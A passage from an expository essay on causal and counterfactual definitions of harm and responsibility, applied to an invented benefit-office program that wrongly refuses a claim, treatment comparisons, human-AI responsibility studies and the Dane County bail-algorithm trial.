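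The first row is the most debatable because it relies on a world in which the car drives straight at a stationary vehicle and somehow does not hit it. Carlson and colleagues discuss essentially the same kind of case and deny that it involves any harm. Someone who agrees with them could treat only strict harm as harm.

### The benefit refusal

For the benefit claim, let u = 1 if the office pays the man and u = 0 if it refuses him. He is entitled to the money, so the natural default is d = 1. The refusal therefore meets H1, and the verdicts depend on causation. If his savings had been over the limit, the natural default would be 0, and refusing him would not have harmed anyone.

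With a backup reviewer, B = (not-A) and H, while R = A or B. The caseworker never saw the file, so B is actually 0. If we hold B at 0 and set A to 0, R becomes 0. The program's refusal is therefore a cause and harmed the man, just as the heart attack harmed Batman on this definition. The harm is also strict, because H3 fails only when the alternative would have been worse. If the program had not refused and nothing were held fixed, the caseworker would have left him equally badly off. The caseworker's readiness to refuse is still not a cause.

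Beckers and colleagues give a similar example in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp, mistaking it for a rebel group's camp. The rebels were about to kill everyone in the refugee camp. The refugees would have died either way, but intuitively, the drone harmed them.

With a parallel reviewer, R = A or H. If we set A to 0, we may hold H only at 1, so R stays at 1 and the program's refusal is not a cause. Neither is the caseworker's, for the same reason. If we set both to 0, the office pays the man, so the pair of refusals is a cause and each refusal is part of it. On this definition, as on the plural account of harm, the two refusals together harmed the man and neither did so alone.

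Joint approval is straightforward because every but-for cause is also an actual cause. If a signing reviewer would refuse no matter what the program recommended, the program's output is not a cause, even if she gave it some weight.

When the program has replaced the caseworker, its output is a but-for cause and harmed the man. Whether deploying it harmed him depends on the variables. Let D = 1 if the office deploys the program. In the first model, one variable T records who decides the claim:

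- D = 1
- T = D (1 if the program decides, 0 if the caseworker does)
- R = 1 for either value of T, because both misread back payments

Nothing we do to D changes R, so the deployment is not a cause. The second model has separate variables for the two possible refusals:

- D = 1
- P = D (the program refuses the claim)
- Q = not-D (the caseworker refuses the claim)
- R = P or Q

If we now hold Q at its actual value of 0 and set D to 0, then P becomes 0, nobody refuses the claim, and R = 0. The deployment is therefore a cause, and it strictly harmed the man. The verdict in Hall's train case reverses in the same way if each track has its own variable.

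The man's lawyer could also add an option, as Bob did. If the office could have deployed a program that reads back payments correctly, deploying this one instead is a but-for cause of the refusal.

### Who chooses the variables

The result in the parallel case depends just as much on which variables the model includes. Halpern uses a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match could have started to show that part of a cause becomes a cause by itself if the model describes how the outcome came about. In the benefit office, we could add variables for "only the program refused", "only the caseworker refused" and "both refused". The first two are 0 because both refused. If we hold them at 0 and set A to 0, no kind of refusal occurs, so the program's refusal is a cause by itself. By the same reasoning, so is the caseworker's. Halpern considers this a virtue, because someone who includes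 such variables evidently cares about the mechanism.

But one can also add just one of these variables. If the model has a variable for "only the caseworker refused" and none for the other two, the program's refusal is a cause and the caseworker's is not even part of one. The software company's expert could instead add only "only the program refused" and clear the program. The model that clears the caseworker has the same equations as the model of the backup arrangement, even though she never saw the man's file in that arrangement and refused him in this one.

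In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) proved that someone who keeps adding variables, while preserving every relation between the old ones, can switch the answer between "cause" and "not a cause" infinitely often. One of the two restraints he offers is that adding a variable commits the modeller to the possibility of intervening on it. If an office's computer handles double refusals in a separate routine, a variable for that routine could meet this condition, since someone could switch the routine off, but a variable that an expert invents for a trial might not.

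The other restraint is normality. We rank possible worlds by how normal they are. When we apply AC2, we ignore any world less normal than the actual one. Adding variables can then turn a cause into a non-cause, but never the reverse. Normality also gives the intuitive answer for the train, because a world where the switch points left but the train does not take the left-hand track is abnormal.

Requiring normality would also rule out the deployment as a cause, because it is abnormal for a caseworker who misreads back payments to get the file and not refuse it. But the verdict that the backup arrangement's output is a cause relies on the same abnormal world. If "normal" means usual, neither the deployment nor the backup arrangement's output is a cause. If it means what the office is supposed to do, paying an entitled man is normal and both are causes. Normality therefore does not distinguish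 the choice of a route from the refusal itself, which was also the difficulty with the NESS test.

In *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) concluded that people who use a causal model have to justify it, and that principles for doing so needed far more work. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) extends the definition beyond structural equations and treats the set of facts we may hold fixed as an explicit parameter, so a modeller must at least declare that choice.

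Researchers still disagree about how to define a cause. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) calls the Halpern-Pearl definitions the most influential account, but reports that some authors have stopped looking for a single definition. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) criticises the theorists Andreas and Günther, who have proposed seven accounts between them.

### The missed tumour

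Beckers and colleagues also describe a dispute over a default. A hospital uses a program that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors overall, but the program misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that the patient would probably have lived if a human had read the scan. The hospital argues that using the program is the best policy, so the death should be compared only with outcomes possible under that policy.

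On their analysis, the family and the hospital have chosen different defaults. That analysis fits the family's side better than the hospital's. For H1 not to hold, the hospital would need a default so low that dying of a treatable tumour does not fall below it. The hospital seems instead to be arguing that "a human reads this scan" should not be among the values of the variable, which is closer to the manufacturer's refusal to count "alert Bob" as an option.

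The benefit office could say that it normally refuses claimants with back payments, whoever decides, so the default is 0. But by that reasoning, any mistake would be harmless if the office made it often enough. The man would reply that the default is what the law entitles him to. Beckers and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing the default. They regard this flexibility as an advantage because reasonable people disagree about harm, but it also means that the formal test cannot decide a case in which the parties disagree about the default.

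### Too much harm

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) measure harm against a default action. They argue that an event can cause a bad outcome without harming anyone. In their main counterexample, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

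Under AC2, we can hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter doesn't fire and suppose that the officer swims out. The second sharpshooter then doesn't fire either, and the soldier lives. So the officer's decision caused the death and harmed the soldier, although the soldier would have died either way. H3 doesn't change this result, because the alternative would have been equally bad.

The officer is like the office that chose between the program and the caseworker, because his decision determined only who fired, just as the deployment determined only who refused. Anyone who thinks the officer did not harm the soldier has a reason to reject the second model of the deployment.

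Another counterexample concerns the use of a single default. Alice keeps her golf clubs, which she has no obligation to give to Bob. Eve then robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a club. The default must be high enough for Eve's robbery to count as harm, but then Alice's decision to keep her clubs also counts as harm. In the benefit case, a neighbour who knew about the back payments and chose not to tell the office might have harmed the man just as the program did.

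In the third counterexample, by contrast, the definition misses a harm. Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve replaces it out of pity. Bob ends up with what he started with, so H1 fails and the theft counts as harmless. The refusal would likewise count as harmless if a charity paid the man's rent. One could avoid this by defining the outcome as what the office paid him rather than how he ended up, but that is another choice the modeller has to make.

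### The cost of computing it

Deciding whether an event harmed someone is DP-complete, so it is likely to take time exponential in the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, because most disputes about harm need only a few variables with a few values each. Richens and colleagues disagree, because they think most applications of machine learning have far too many possibilities to check them all. Even their simple model of drug doses has continuous doses and outcomes.

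To divide responsibility, a court needs to find all the causes, which is harder than checking one. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents the first method guaranteed to find every actual cause under the modified definition. The method supposes that the outcome did not happen and works backwards to the combinations of values that could produce that result. In tests on random models, it was practical for up to 15 yes-or-no variables, though the computation still grows exponentially in the worst case. That is more than enough for the benefit office case, which can be worked out by hand.

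### How much harm

In a sequel, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same three authors define the amount of harm relative to an alternative as:

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

For a single alternative, the amount of harm is the default utility or the utility of the better outcome o′, whichever is lower, minus the utility of the actual outcome. The harm an event caused is the largest of these amounts over all the alternatives. Suppose the customary tip, which sets the default, is $20 but Alice has only $5 in cash, and a tip's utility is its dollar value divided by 100. If she leaves $1, she harms the waiter by 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she leaves all $5, she does not harm him.

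For Bob, the formula gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, whether or not alerting him was an option. The extra option matters only if we count strict harm alone, in which case it raises the figure from 0 to 0.5.

Beckers and colleagues warn against simply adding up expected harms when a policy affects many people. They suggest a penalty when the harm falls disproportionately on a group that the modeller has listed in advance. In the earlier example of 100 wrongful refusals, the penalty could apply if most of the refusals fell on people with back payments and the modeller had listed those people as a group.

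A medical example shows why it matters whether a harm would have happened anyway. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a death rate of 20%, but doctors prefer Treatment 1, under which the patients who die would have died anyway.

| | Harmed by Treatment 1 | Harmed by Treatment 2 |
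|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

Richens and colleagues compare each treatment with no treatment. By this measure, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would also have died without it. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, but half of them would have died of the disease anyway, so only 10% of patients count as harmed. Beckers and colleagues count all 20%, because the treatment killed these patients before the disease could. They also compare the two treatments with each other. Of the 20% of patients who die after Treatment 1, four in five would have survived Treatment 2, so 16% of patients count as harmed by Treatment 1.

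The two groups disagree about which baseline to measure harm against. Richens and colleagues reply that medicine usually measures the harm of a drug against a placebo, not against the best treatment for each patient. Beckers and colleagues point out that if no treatment is the default action, a doctor who treats nobody does no harm, even though half the patients die. In Beckers and colleagues' own analysis, the harm of Treatment 1 depends on what else is available, and would drop from 16% to 0% without Treatment 2.

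Comparing options in pairs has a different drawback. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes three tuberculosis treatments for which the counterfactual definition ranks B as less harmful than A, C as less harmful than B, but C as more harmful than A. The paper recommends ranking treatments by expected utility, which cannot produce such a cycle. An agency choosing among two programs and a caseworker could face the same problem.

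Recent work on AI systems uses both kinds of measure. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses Beckers and colleagues' work as its example of a causal account of harm, and defines a "causal harm gap" between an AI agent's decision and a baseline decision that avoided the bad outcome. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies programs that learn by trial and error, uses a harm rate, which is the proportion of people for whom the action that is better on average turns out worse than the alternative. Under this measure, someone who would have fared equally badly under both actions, like the man with the back payment, does not count as harmed.

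## Harm measured against what the human would have done

Richens and colleagues turn the CCA into a numerical measure of harm by comparing an action with a default action. They leave the choice of default to whoever asks about the harm. If the benefit office chooses the caseworker's decision as the default, the program did the man no harm, because she would have refused him too. If the office chooses a correct decision instead, the program did him the full harm of the refusal.

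### Two treatments with the same survival rate

In their example of two treatments with the same death rate, Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients. To derive these figures, Richens and colleagues give patients three hidden traits, each independent of the others:

- Half of patients are robust, so they would recover without treatment.
- 40% are resistant to Treatment 1.
- 20% are allergic to Treatment 2.

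A patient dies after Treatment 1 only if she is resistant and not robust, as are 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of patients. None of them would have recovered untreated. Treatment 2 kills every allergic patient and cures the rest. Half of the allergic patients are robust, so it harms 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of all patients.

The 10% figure depends on allergy and robustness being independent. Treatment 2 would harm 20% of patients if only robust patients had the allergy, and nobody if no robust patient had it. A trial would find the same survival rates in all three cases.

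The general formula for the harm of an action a, in context x and after outcome y, is:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

Here ā is the default action, U is the person's utility, and the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default might have produced. Each possible loss counts in proportion to its probability given what actually happened. The "max" turns gains into zeros, so they cannot cancel losses.

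Suppose survival has utility 1, death has utility 0, and the default is no treatment. A patient who died after Treatment 2 had an even chance of surviving without it, so her harm is 0.5. Before treatment, each patient has a 0.2 chance of being allergic, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

Benefit has the same formula with the subtraction reversed. Theorem 1 connects the two:

expected utility of a − expected utility of the default = expected benefit − expected harm

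Both treatments raise survival from 50% to 80%. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while Treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. The theorem is true because any difference in utility is either a gain or a loss, and the two formulas count gains and losses separately.

Anyone who cares only about survival is therefore indifferent between the treatments, although doctors prefer the first. To represent the doctors' preference, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty for harm from utility, V = U − λh, where h is harm and λ measures aversion to it. A decision maker who maximizes V accepts one more unit of harm only for at least 1 + λ units of benefit. With λ = 1, V is 0.8 for Treatment 1 and 0.7 for Treatment 2.

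Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. Alice has invested $80 and expects to get back $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, because the trade doesn't reduce the variance. If it is cautious enough, it cancels the investment. An assistant that penalises harm, with the untouched investment as the default, ignores losses that Alice would have suffered anyway. It makes the trade if λ, the weight on the harm penalty, is above about 12, and otherwise multiplies the investment by 20.

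### What outcome data cannot guarantee

Richens and colleagues call an objective "factual" if it depends only on the context, the action and the actual outcome. Survival, profit and user ratings are all factual objectives, and so are those of standard machine learning methods. The theorems concern needlessly harmful actions, where some other available action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. (The paper's own term is "strictly harmful", which has a different meaning in Beckers and colleagues' work.)

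Maximising V never leads to a needlessly harmful action if λ is above zero (Theorem 2). This follows almost directly from the definition, because such an action would always score lower than the alternative.

Theorem 3 concerns an agent that maximises the person's own expected utility. It assumes that either of two actions, one of them the default, could turn out better depending on their outcomes. Under that assumption, people's responses to the actions can change in a way that makes the agent's objective permit a needlessly harmful choice. Theorem 4 extends this result to every factual objective if there are at least two alternatives to the default. These objectives still permit such choices even if the agent is retrained after the change.

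The proof of Theorem 4 works like the variations on the allergy example. It keeps every action's success rate the same and changes only which people each action fails. The first action is more harmful than the second in one version of the world and less harmful in another. A factual objective ranks the actions the same way in both versions, so it permits the wrong choice in at least one.

These results are weaker than they sound because they show only that a bad change exists, not that it is likely. An objective also counts as harmful if even one of its best policies is needlessly harmful, so a tie for best is enough, as with the two treatments. If two worlds can produce the same success rates but different amounts of harm, a trial that measures only success rates cannot determine how much harm there is.

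The paper's practical example is the antipsychotic aripiprazole, with a dose-response model from a meta-analysis of randomised trials. The default is a dose of zero. The best dose for average symptoms is 19.3 mg a day, which falls to 17.3 mg with λ = 100. Near the best dose, each extra milligram adds little average improvement but a lot of expected harm. A lower dose can therefore halve the harm while reducing the average effect by only 0.2%, or cut the harm by 90% while reducing the effect by 2%. The calculation assumes that random variation in a patient's symptoms would have been the same at either dose. Nobody can check this directly, because a patient cannot take both doses at once.

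### A thousand claims

Other researchers have made the unaided human the default against which harm is measured. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study programs that give an expert a shortlist of answers and require her to choose from it. By their definition, such a program causes harm only if she is wrong with the shortlist and would have been right alone, so the harm is zero when she would have been wrong anyway. They found a trade-off between accuracy and this harm in two sets of human predictions.

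To see what follows from that default, suppose the benefit office receives 1,000 valid claims. The program wrongly refuses 100 of them, and the caseworker would also have wrongly refused 100, including 60 of the same ones.

| | She would refuse | She would pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program refuses | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Program pays | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If a payment has utility 1, a refusal has utility 0, and the caseworker's decision is the default, the program harms 40 people and benefits 40 others. Theorem 1 implies that the average result is unchanged. The 60 people whom both would refuse, including the man with the back payment, add nothing to the harm because their utility is 0 either way.

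If the reviewer were less predictable, the program's refusal of the applicant would count as a partial harm. For example, if she catches the mistake in three out of ten files like his, the refusal counts as 0.3 of a harm.

It is reasonable to leave out the 60 when assessing the decision to deploy the program. Keeping the caseworker would not have helped them, and including them would attribute to the switch mistakes that the office was already making. But the resulting figure of 40 is not the number of people the office wronged, and it cannot be used to decide who is liable. If the caseworker's mistakes would have been negligent, the office could not leave out the 60 under the reasoning in *Bolitho*.

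A program can also score well on this measure by copying the caseworker. A program that wrongly refuses the same 100 people she would has a harm of zero. Another program might fix all 100 of her mistakes and make 50 new ones, for a benefit of 100 and a harm of 50. An office with λ = 2 would weigh 100 against 3 × 50 and choose the copy, even though it wrongly refuses twice as many people. A software company could therefore reduce its measured harm by training the program on the office's old mistakes.

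Finally, aversion to harm favours whichever arrangement is the default. In the table, the program and the caseworker are equally accurate, so with any λ above zero the office should keep the caseworker. But if the program has been running for years and the office is thinking of going back to her, the program is the natural default. Switching to her would then harm 40 people and benefit 40, so the office should keep the program.

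### A competent reviewer, or a correct decision

Richens and colleagues treat the choice of default as part of the question, as a medical trial must specify what it compares a drug with, and do not say which default is right in general. Ordinary language often implies one. If guidelines require Treatment 1 but a doctor leaves a patient untreated and the patient dies, the implied default is Treatment 1. On the figures above, the harm is 0.6, because six in ten of the patients who die untreated would have survived with Treatment 1. If a passer-by with no duty to the patient does nothing, the implied default is no treatment, and the passer-by did no harm. For negligence, Richens and colleagues suggest comparing the decision with a standard clinical policy.

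The equivalent for the benefit office is a competent reviewer. Suppose a careful caseworker would wrongly refuse only 20 of the 1,000 claims, all among the 60, because the paperwork in those 20 files would mislead anyone.

| Default | People the program harms | People it benefits | The man with the back payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual caseworker | 40 | 40 | Not harmed |
| A competent reviewer | 80 | 0 | Harmed |
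| A correct decision | 100 | 0 | Harmed |

The actual caseworker also harms 80 people by the second standard and 100 by the third, so she does no better than the program by either. If the office wants to know whether it served the man properly, comparison with a competent reviewer is the best default of the three, because it excludes mistakes that reasonable care would not prevent. Someone has to decide what a competent reviewer would have done with each file, much as the court in *Bolitho* had to decide what a competent doctor would have done.

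If the default is a correct decision, the measure is no longer counterfactual. An entitled person always gets a utility of 1 under the default, so the harm is 1 minus the utility he actually received, regardless of what the caseworker would have done. Minimising harm is then the same as minimising wrongful refusals. Theorem 4 does not apply, because no alternative can turn out better than this default. The dispute over counterfactual objectives therefore matters only if the default can be wrong.

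Beckers and colleagues' objection about the doctor who treats nobody applies to any default. If Treatment 2 were standard practice, a patient with the allergy could die from it without being counted as harmed. Richens and colleagues do prove that the default's expected harm is always zero, but reply that this means only that an action is no worse than itself. In their view, using the default as a baseline does not imply that it is morally acceptable. Treatment 2 may still have harmed the patient compared with no treatment.

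The reply is logically sound, but it does not solve the office's problem. An objective such as V needs one default. If the caseworker is the default, the penalty applies to the program's 40 new victims but not to any of her 100. Calling her only a baseline does not change which option scores best.

Someone who chooses the default after the harm has occurred can pick the one that makes the harm look smallest. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the side effects of AI agents' actions, addresses this by fixing a safe default in a contract beforehand, so the operator cannot change it after seeing the price. An agency could similarly specify in its purchase contract whether it will judge the program against its current staff or a competent reviewer.

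*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* computes its causal harm gap from the AI agent's internal model of the world. If a program in the benefit office estimated its own harm this way, it would need to predict the caseworker's decisions. If it wrongly predicted that she would make the same mistakes, it would underestimate the harm it did.

### Blocking the route through the caseworker

Richens and colleagues have a second, path-specific version of their measure for cases of preemption. For example, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, but Eve would have robbed him if Alice had not. Compared with a default in which Alice does not rob Bob, the total harm is zero because Eve robs him instead. The path-specific version excludes the effect of Alice's action on Eve's. In the default, Eve therefore does nothing, as in the actual case, and Bob keeps his clubs, so Alice's direct harm is 1.

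With a backup reviewer, the total harm of the program's refusal is zero because the caseworker takes over. If we block the route from the program to her desk, she stays out of it, the office pays the man, and the direct harm is 1. For the deployment, blocking the route through the caseworker makes all 100 wrongful refusals count, as they do with a correct decision as the default. (If some of the claims were invalid, the two methods would differ, since blocking her review would leave nobody to refuse them.)

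When the reviewer works in parallel with the program, her refusal does not depend on the program's, so there is no route to block. She would still refuse the man if the program approved him, so both the total and the direct harm of the program's refusal are zero.

The analyst has to choose between direct and total harm, because the equations do not determine which to use. Richens and colleagues show this with two stories. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob before Eve can steal $2. In the second, Alice shoots Bob from a distance because Eve is about to torture him to death. Both stories have the same causal model, in which Alice's act prevents something worse, yet most people think she harmed Bob only in the first. Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because Alice fired in order to stop Eve.

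By that reasoning, an office's purpose might matter, though it seems a poor guide to how badly the man fared. An office that brought in the program to prevent the caseworker's mistakes has some claim to the total figure, while one that only wanted to save her salary resembles the thief. The two figures measure different things, and an agency that reports only the total leaves out what its program did to the man.

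### The statisticians' objections

Dawid and Senn, statisticians who study medical decisions, make the sharpest criticism of counterfactual harm. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), they call the approach "dangerously misguided". They mainly criticize work by Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, but they say the paper by Richens and colleagues is based on a similar idea.

In one of their examples, 49% of men recover with a treatment and 21% without it. Mueller and Pearl's numbers imply that no man would recover both with and without the treatment, so it benefits 49% and harms 21%. Suppose a doctor who wants to "first, do no harm" treats a man only if the chance of benefit is more than three times the chance of harm, which corresponds to λ = 2. Because 49% is less than three times 21%, she treats no men, and only 21% recover instead of 49%. Dawid and Senn find it hard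 to see how this could be ethical.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, make the same point more generally, arguing that if policymakers optimise a counterfactual objective, "in general, more people will die". They contrast counterfactual harm with "interventionist" harm, which occurs when a patient gets a treatment with a lower expected utility than the alternative, given what doctors know about patients like him. By that definition, replacing a caseworker with an equally accurate program harms nobody, however much their mistakes overlap. They say they promote neither approach.

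This objection is correct about large values of λ. Suppose a program fixes 60 of the caseworker's mistakes and makes 40 new ones, so that wrongful refusals fall from 100 to 80. An office with λ = 1 counts the benefit as 60 and the harm as 2 × 40 = 80, so it rejects the program, which leaves 20 more wrongful refusals than if it had accepted. But a very small λ affects the choice only when the options are almost equally good on average. It would favour Treatment 1 over Treatment 2 without causing any more deaths, while an objective based on survival alone ranks the two equally.

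Someone might also accept that a counterfactual measure of harm can favor the option with the worse overall outcome. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) responds to a counterexample by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil about Russian roulette. A player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. A counterfactual utility that counts being saved by the second gun half as much as being killed by it selects the first gun, which is absurd. Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge choosing between release and cash bail. About 83% of people would avoid rearrest if released and 86% with bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%. A judge might reasonably prefer release because she gives more weight to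 harm that the state causes by coercion.

They also prove that such preferences can be consistent. Expected counterfactual utility satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, if the preferences cover what would have happened under every option. The axioms can fail if the preferences cover only what actually happens. This answers the charge of incoherence, but a coherent preference can still be bad, and the proof does not establish how much weight an office should give to new victims.

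Sawant and Stensrud describe a related problem, in which comparing options two at a time ranks them in a circle. In their invented example, a sixth of untreated tuberculosis patients die and the rest keep a latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half of patients, with side effects, and leave half with a highly resistant infection. Weak antibiotics cure a sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant infection. At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half do better with weak than with strong, but at least two-thirds do worse with weak than with none. The ranking is circular because the default changes after each comparison. If an office always measures harm against the same default, each option gets a single score and the ranking can't be circular. If it instead treats each new program as the default for judging the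 next, it could return to a program it had already replaced.

The remaining objection is that counterfactual harm is unobservable. Each patient either takes the drug or does not, so nobody sees both outcomes. Dawid and Senn doubt that the unobserved outcome exists unless the world is fully deterministic. Sarvet and Stensrud add that no patient could find out afterwards whether a counterfactual policy had served them well. They also argue that a government that adopted such a policy would impose unverifiable metaphysical assumptions on its citizens.

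The statisticians' objection is much weaker when comparing two decision makers, because a program and a caseworker can both decide the same claim, whereas a patient cannot both take a drug and go without it. If the caseworker works on copies of the files and does not see the program's output, the office can count the 60 claims that both refused. She might be more or less careful with real files, so the count is only evidence of what she would have done. The objection applies in full if the harm at issue is what the refusal did to the man's health or his tenancy.

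### Who answers for an error the human would also have made

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin also compare a program with a person working alone, to assign responsibility. They first define the blameworthiness of deploying a program as the increase in the probability of error, or zero if there is no increase. For the 1,000 claims it is zero, because the 40 people who gained offset the 40 who lost. They then multiply this by a discount for efficiency, so a cheaper program is less blameworthy for the same errors. That may be a fair way to judge a manager's decision, but the program's lower cost doesn't reduce the loss to a wrongly refused claimant.

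Qi and colleagues' first case study concerns essays by American eighth-graders on whether computers benefit society. Two people had originally marked each essay from 1 to 6, and the researchers replaced one of them with the language model GPT-4. They added its mark to the remaining person's and compared the total with the reference score. The agreement was 0.478, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. They subtracted this from 1 to get a blameworthiness of 0.522.

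This figure does not follow their own definition, which compares the program with humans working alone. Subtracting from 1 compares it with perfect marking instead. Two human markers would not have agreed perfectly with the reference scores either, so the 0.522 includes disagreement that would have occurred without GPT-4.

The second case study adds a way for the program to ask for help. A program examines chest X-rays for pneumonia, decides by itself if it is confident, and otherwise flags the image for a doctor. Qi and colleagues call an error "inevitable" if the doctor alone would also have made it and "avoidable" if not. They assign responsibility as follows:

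| Error | Who is responsible | Number in the X-ray study |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable, and the program flagged the case | The person who decided | 2 |
| Inevitable, and the program did not flag it | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | 83 |
| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | 73 |

The study used a stronger image-recognition model in place of a doctor and a weaker one as the program, on a dataset of 5,863 images. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.896 for the stronger model alone and 0.831 for the combined system. The stronger model would also have made 85 of the 158 errors, or 54%. That share might be lower with a real doctor, since two similar models may make errors on the same images. The study does not report how many of the stronger model's errors the weaker one avoided, so that benefit cannot be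 compared with the 73 errors the stronger model would have avoided.

The classification has a gap when a reviewer sees the program's output. Suppose the program flags a man's claim but recommends refusal, and the caseworker follows the recommendation, though she would have paid him if she had worked alone. The error is avoidable, so the rule assigns it to the AI and the designers of the flagging. But the flagging worked, and the fault lay in the recommendation and perhaps in the caseworker's deference to it.

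If the benefit office's program could flag claims and did not flag the man's, the refusal of his claim would be an inevitable, unflagged error. Qi and colleagues concede that it may seem strange to hold the AI responsible for such an error, because a flag would have changed nothing. They argue that responsibility should depend on a standard under which an AI always considers that asking a person might help, rather than on actual probabilities.

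This is partly right, because the designers could not know which errors a person would catch when they set the threshold for flagging. In the X-ray study, if all the avoidable errors were unflagged, the stand-in would have corrected 73 of the 156 errors that the program did not flag, or 47%. Each failure to flag therefore carried a substantial risk, and it would be arbitrary to excuse the designers whenever the reviewer happened to be prone to the same error. But this makes them responsible for setting a careless threshold, not for each failure to flag. Qi and colleagues also never specify the alternative probabilities that their standard requires, so their rule rests on a judgment about what a responsible program should do rather than on any calculation in the paper.

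The rule also creates a bad incentive. Designers who flag every case shift responsibility for all the inevitable errors to the caseworker. The claimants are no better off, because she makes the same mistakes, and she has less time for each file.

Wright gives a better argument for the same verdict in his account of the driver who never tried his defective brakes. The driver has to press the brakes before the defect matters, and the program has to flag the claim before the caseworker's skill matters. The failure to flag is therefore a cause of the refusal, and her tendency to misread back payments is not. Whether the designers are liable for the refusal is a separate question. Under Wright's "no worse off" limit, it depends on whether her mistake would also have been wrongful.

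## A bail experiment, and the limits of knowing what a judge would have done

In the invented benefit case, we are told what the caseworker would have decided on her own. A real agency has to find this out, but once a signing reviewer has seen the program's output, nobody can observe what she would have decided without it. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, came closer to an answer than most agencies can, by showing the judge a computer-generated recommendation in only a random half of bail hearings.

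### The trial

At the first hearing after an arrest in Dane County, a court commissioner (called a "judge" in most papers on the experiment) decides how the person can leave jail while the case is pending. The commissioner can release the person on a signed promise to return to court, known as a signature bond, or require a deposit of money first, known as cash bail.

The county tested the Public Safety Assessment, a points formula that uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. It scores a defendant's risk of missing a court date and risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula uses these results to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail, and the judge may ignore the recommendation.

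*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the first analysis of the trial, describes how cases were randomly assigned. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and prosecutors could not see which number was next. For even-numbered cases only, staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the history behind them. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family.

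Staff calculated the scores for the odd-numbered cases too, so researchers can compare the tool's recommendation with what the judge decided without seeing it. An early version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives the counts for 1,891 people from the trial's first year.

| | Tool recommended a signature bond | Tool recommended cash bail |
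|---|---|---|
| Judge did not see the recommendation and chose a signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge did not see it and chose cash bail | 89 | 149 |
| Judge saw it and chose a signature bond | 543 | 162 |
| Judge saw it and chose cash bail | 70 | 173 |

The top two rows show the baseline, which comes from real decisions the judge made without the tool. If the county had replaced the judge with the tool in those 943 cases, 344 people would have received cash bail, and the judge would have imposed it on 149 of them anyway.

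The judge agreed with the tool in 75.5% of cases after seeing its recommendation and in 69.9% of cases where the recommendation was hidden, so most of the agreement did not depend on the advice. An auditor with only the first set of cases might wrongly conclude that the judge was following the tool three times out of four. The overall rate of cash bail was nearly the same with the recommendation (25.6%) as without it (25.2%), because seeing the recommendation led the judge to impose cash bail more often when the tool recommended it and less often when it did not.

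### Accuracy with the score, without it, and with the score alone

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper, examines whether the recommendations made the judge's decisions more accurate. It counts cash bail as a mistake if the person would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond, and a signature bond as a mistake if the person goes on to commit one. But nobody knows what a person who received cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

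Random assignment gets around this because roughly the same share of people in each half of the trial would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The judge either gives such a person a signature bond, which is correct, or imposes unnecessary cash bail. So if the share of people who correctly receive signature bonds is one percentage point higher in one half, the share who receive unnecessary cash bail must be about one point lower there, even though nobody knows how large that share is in either half.

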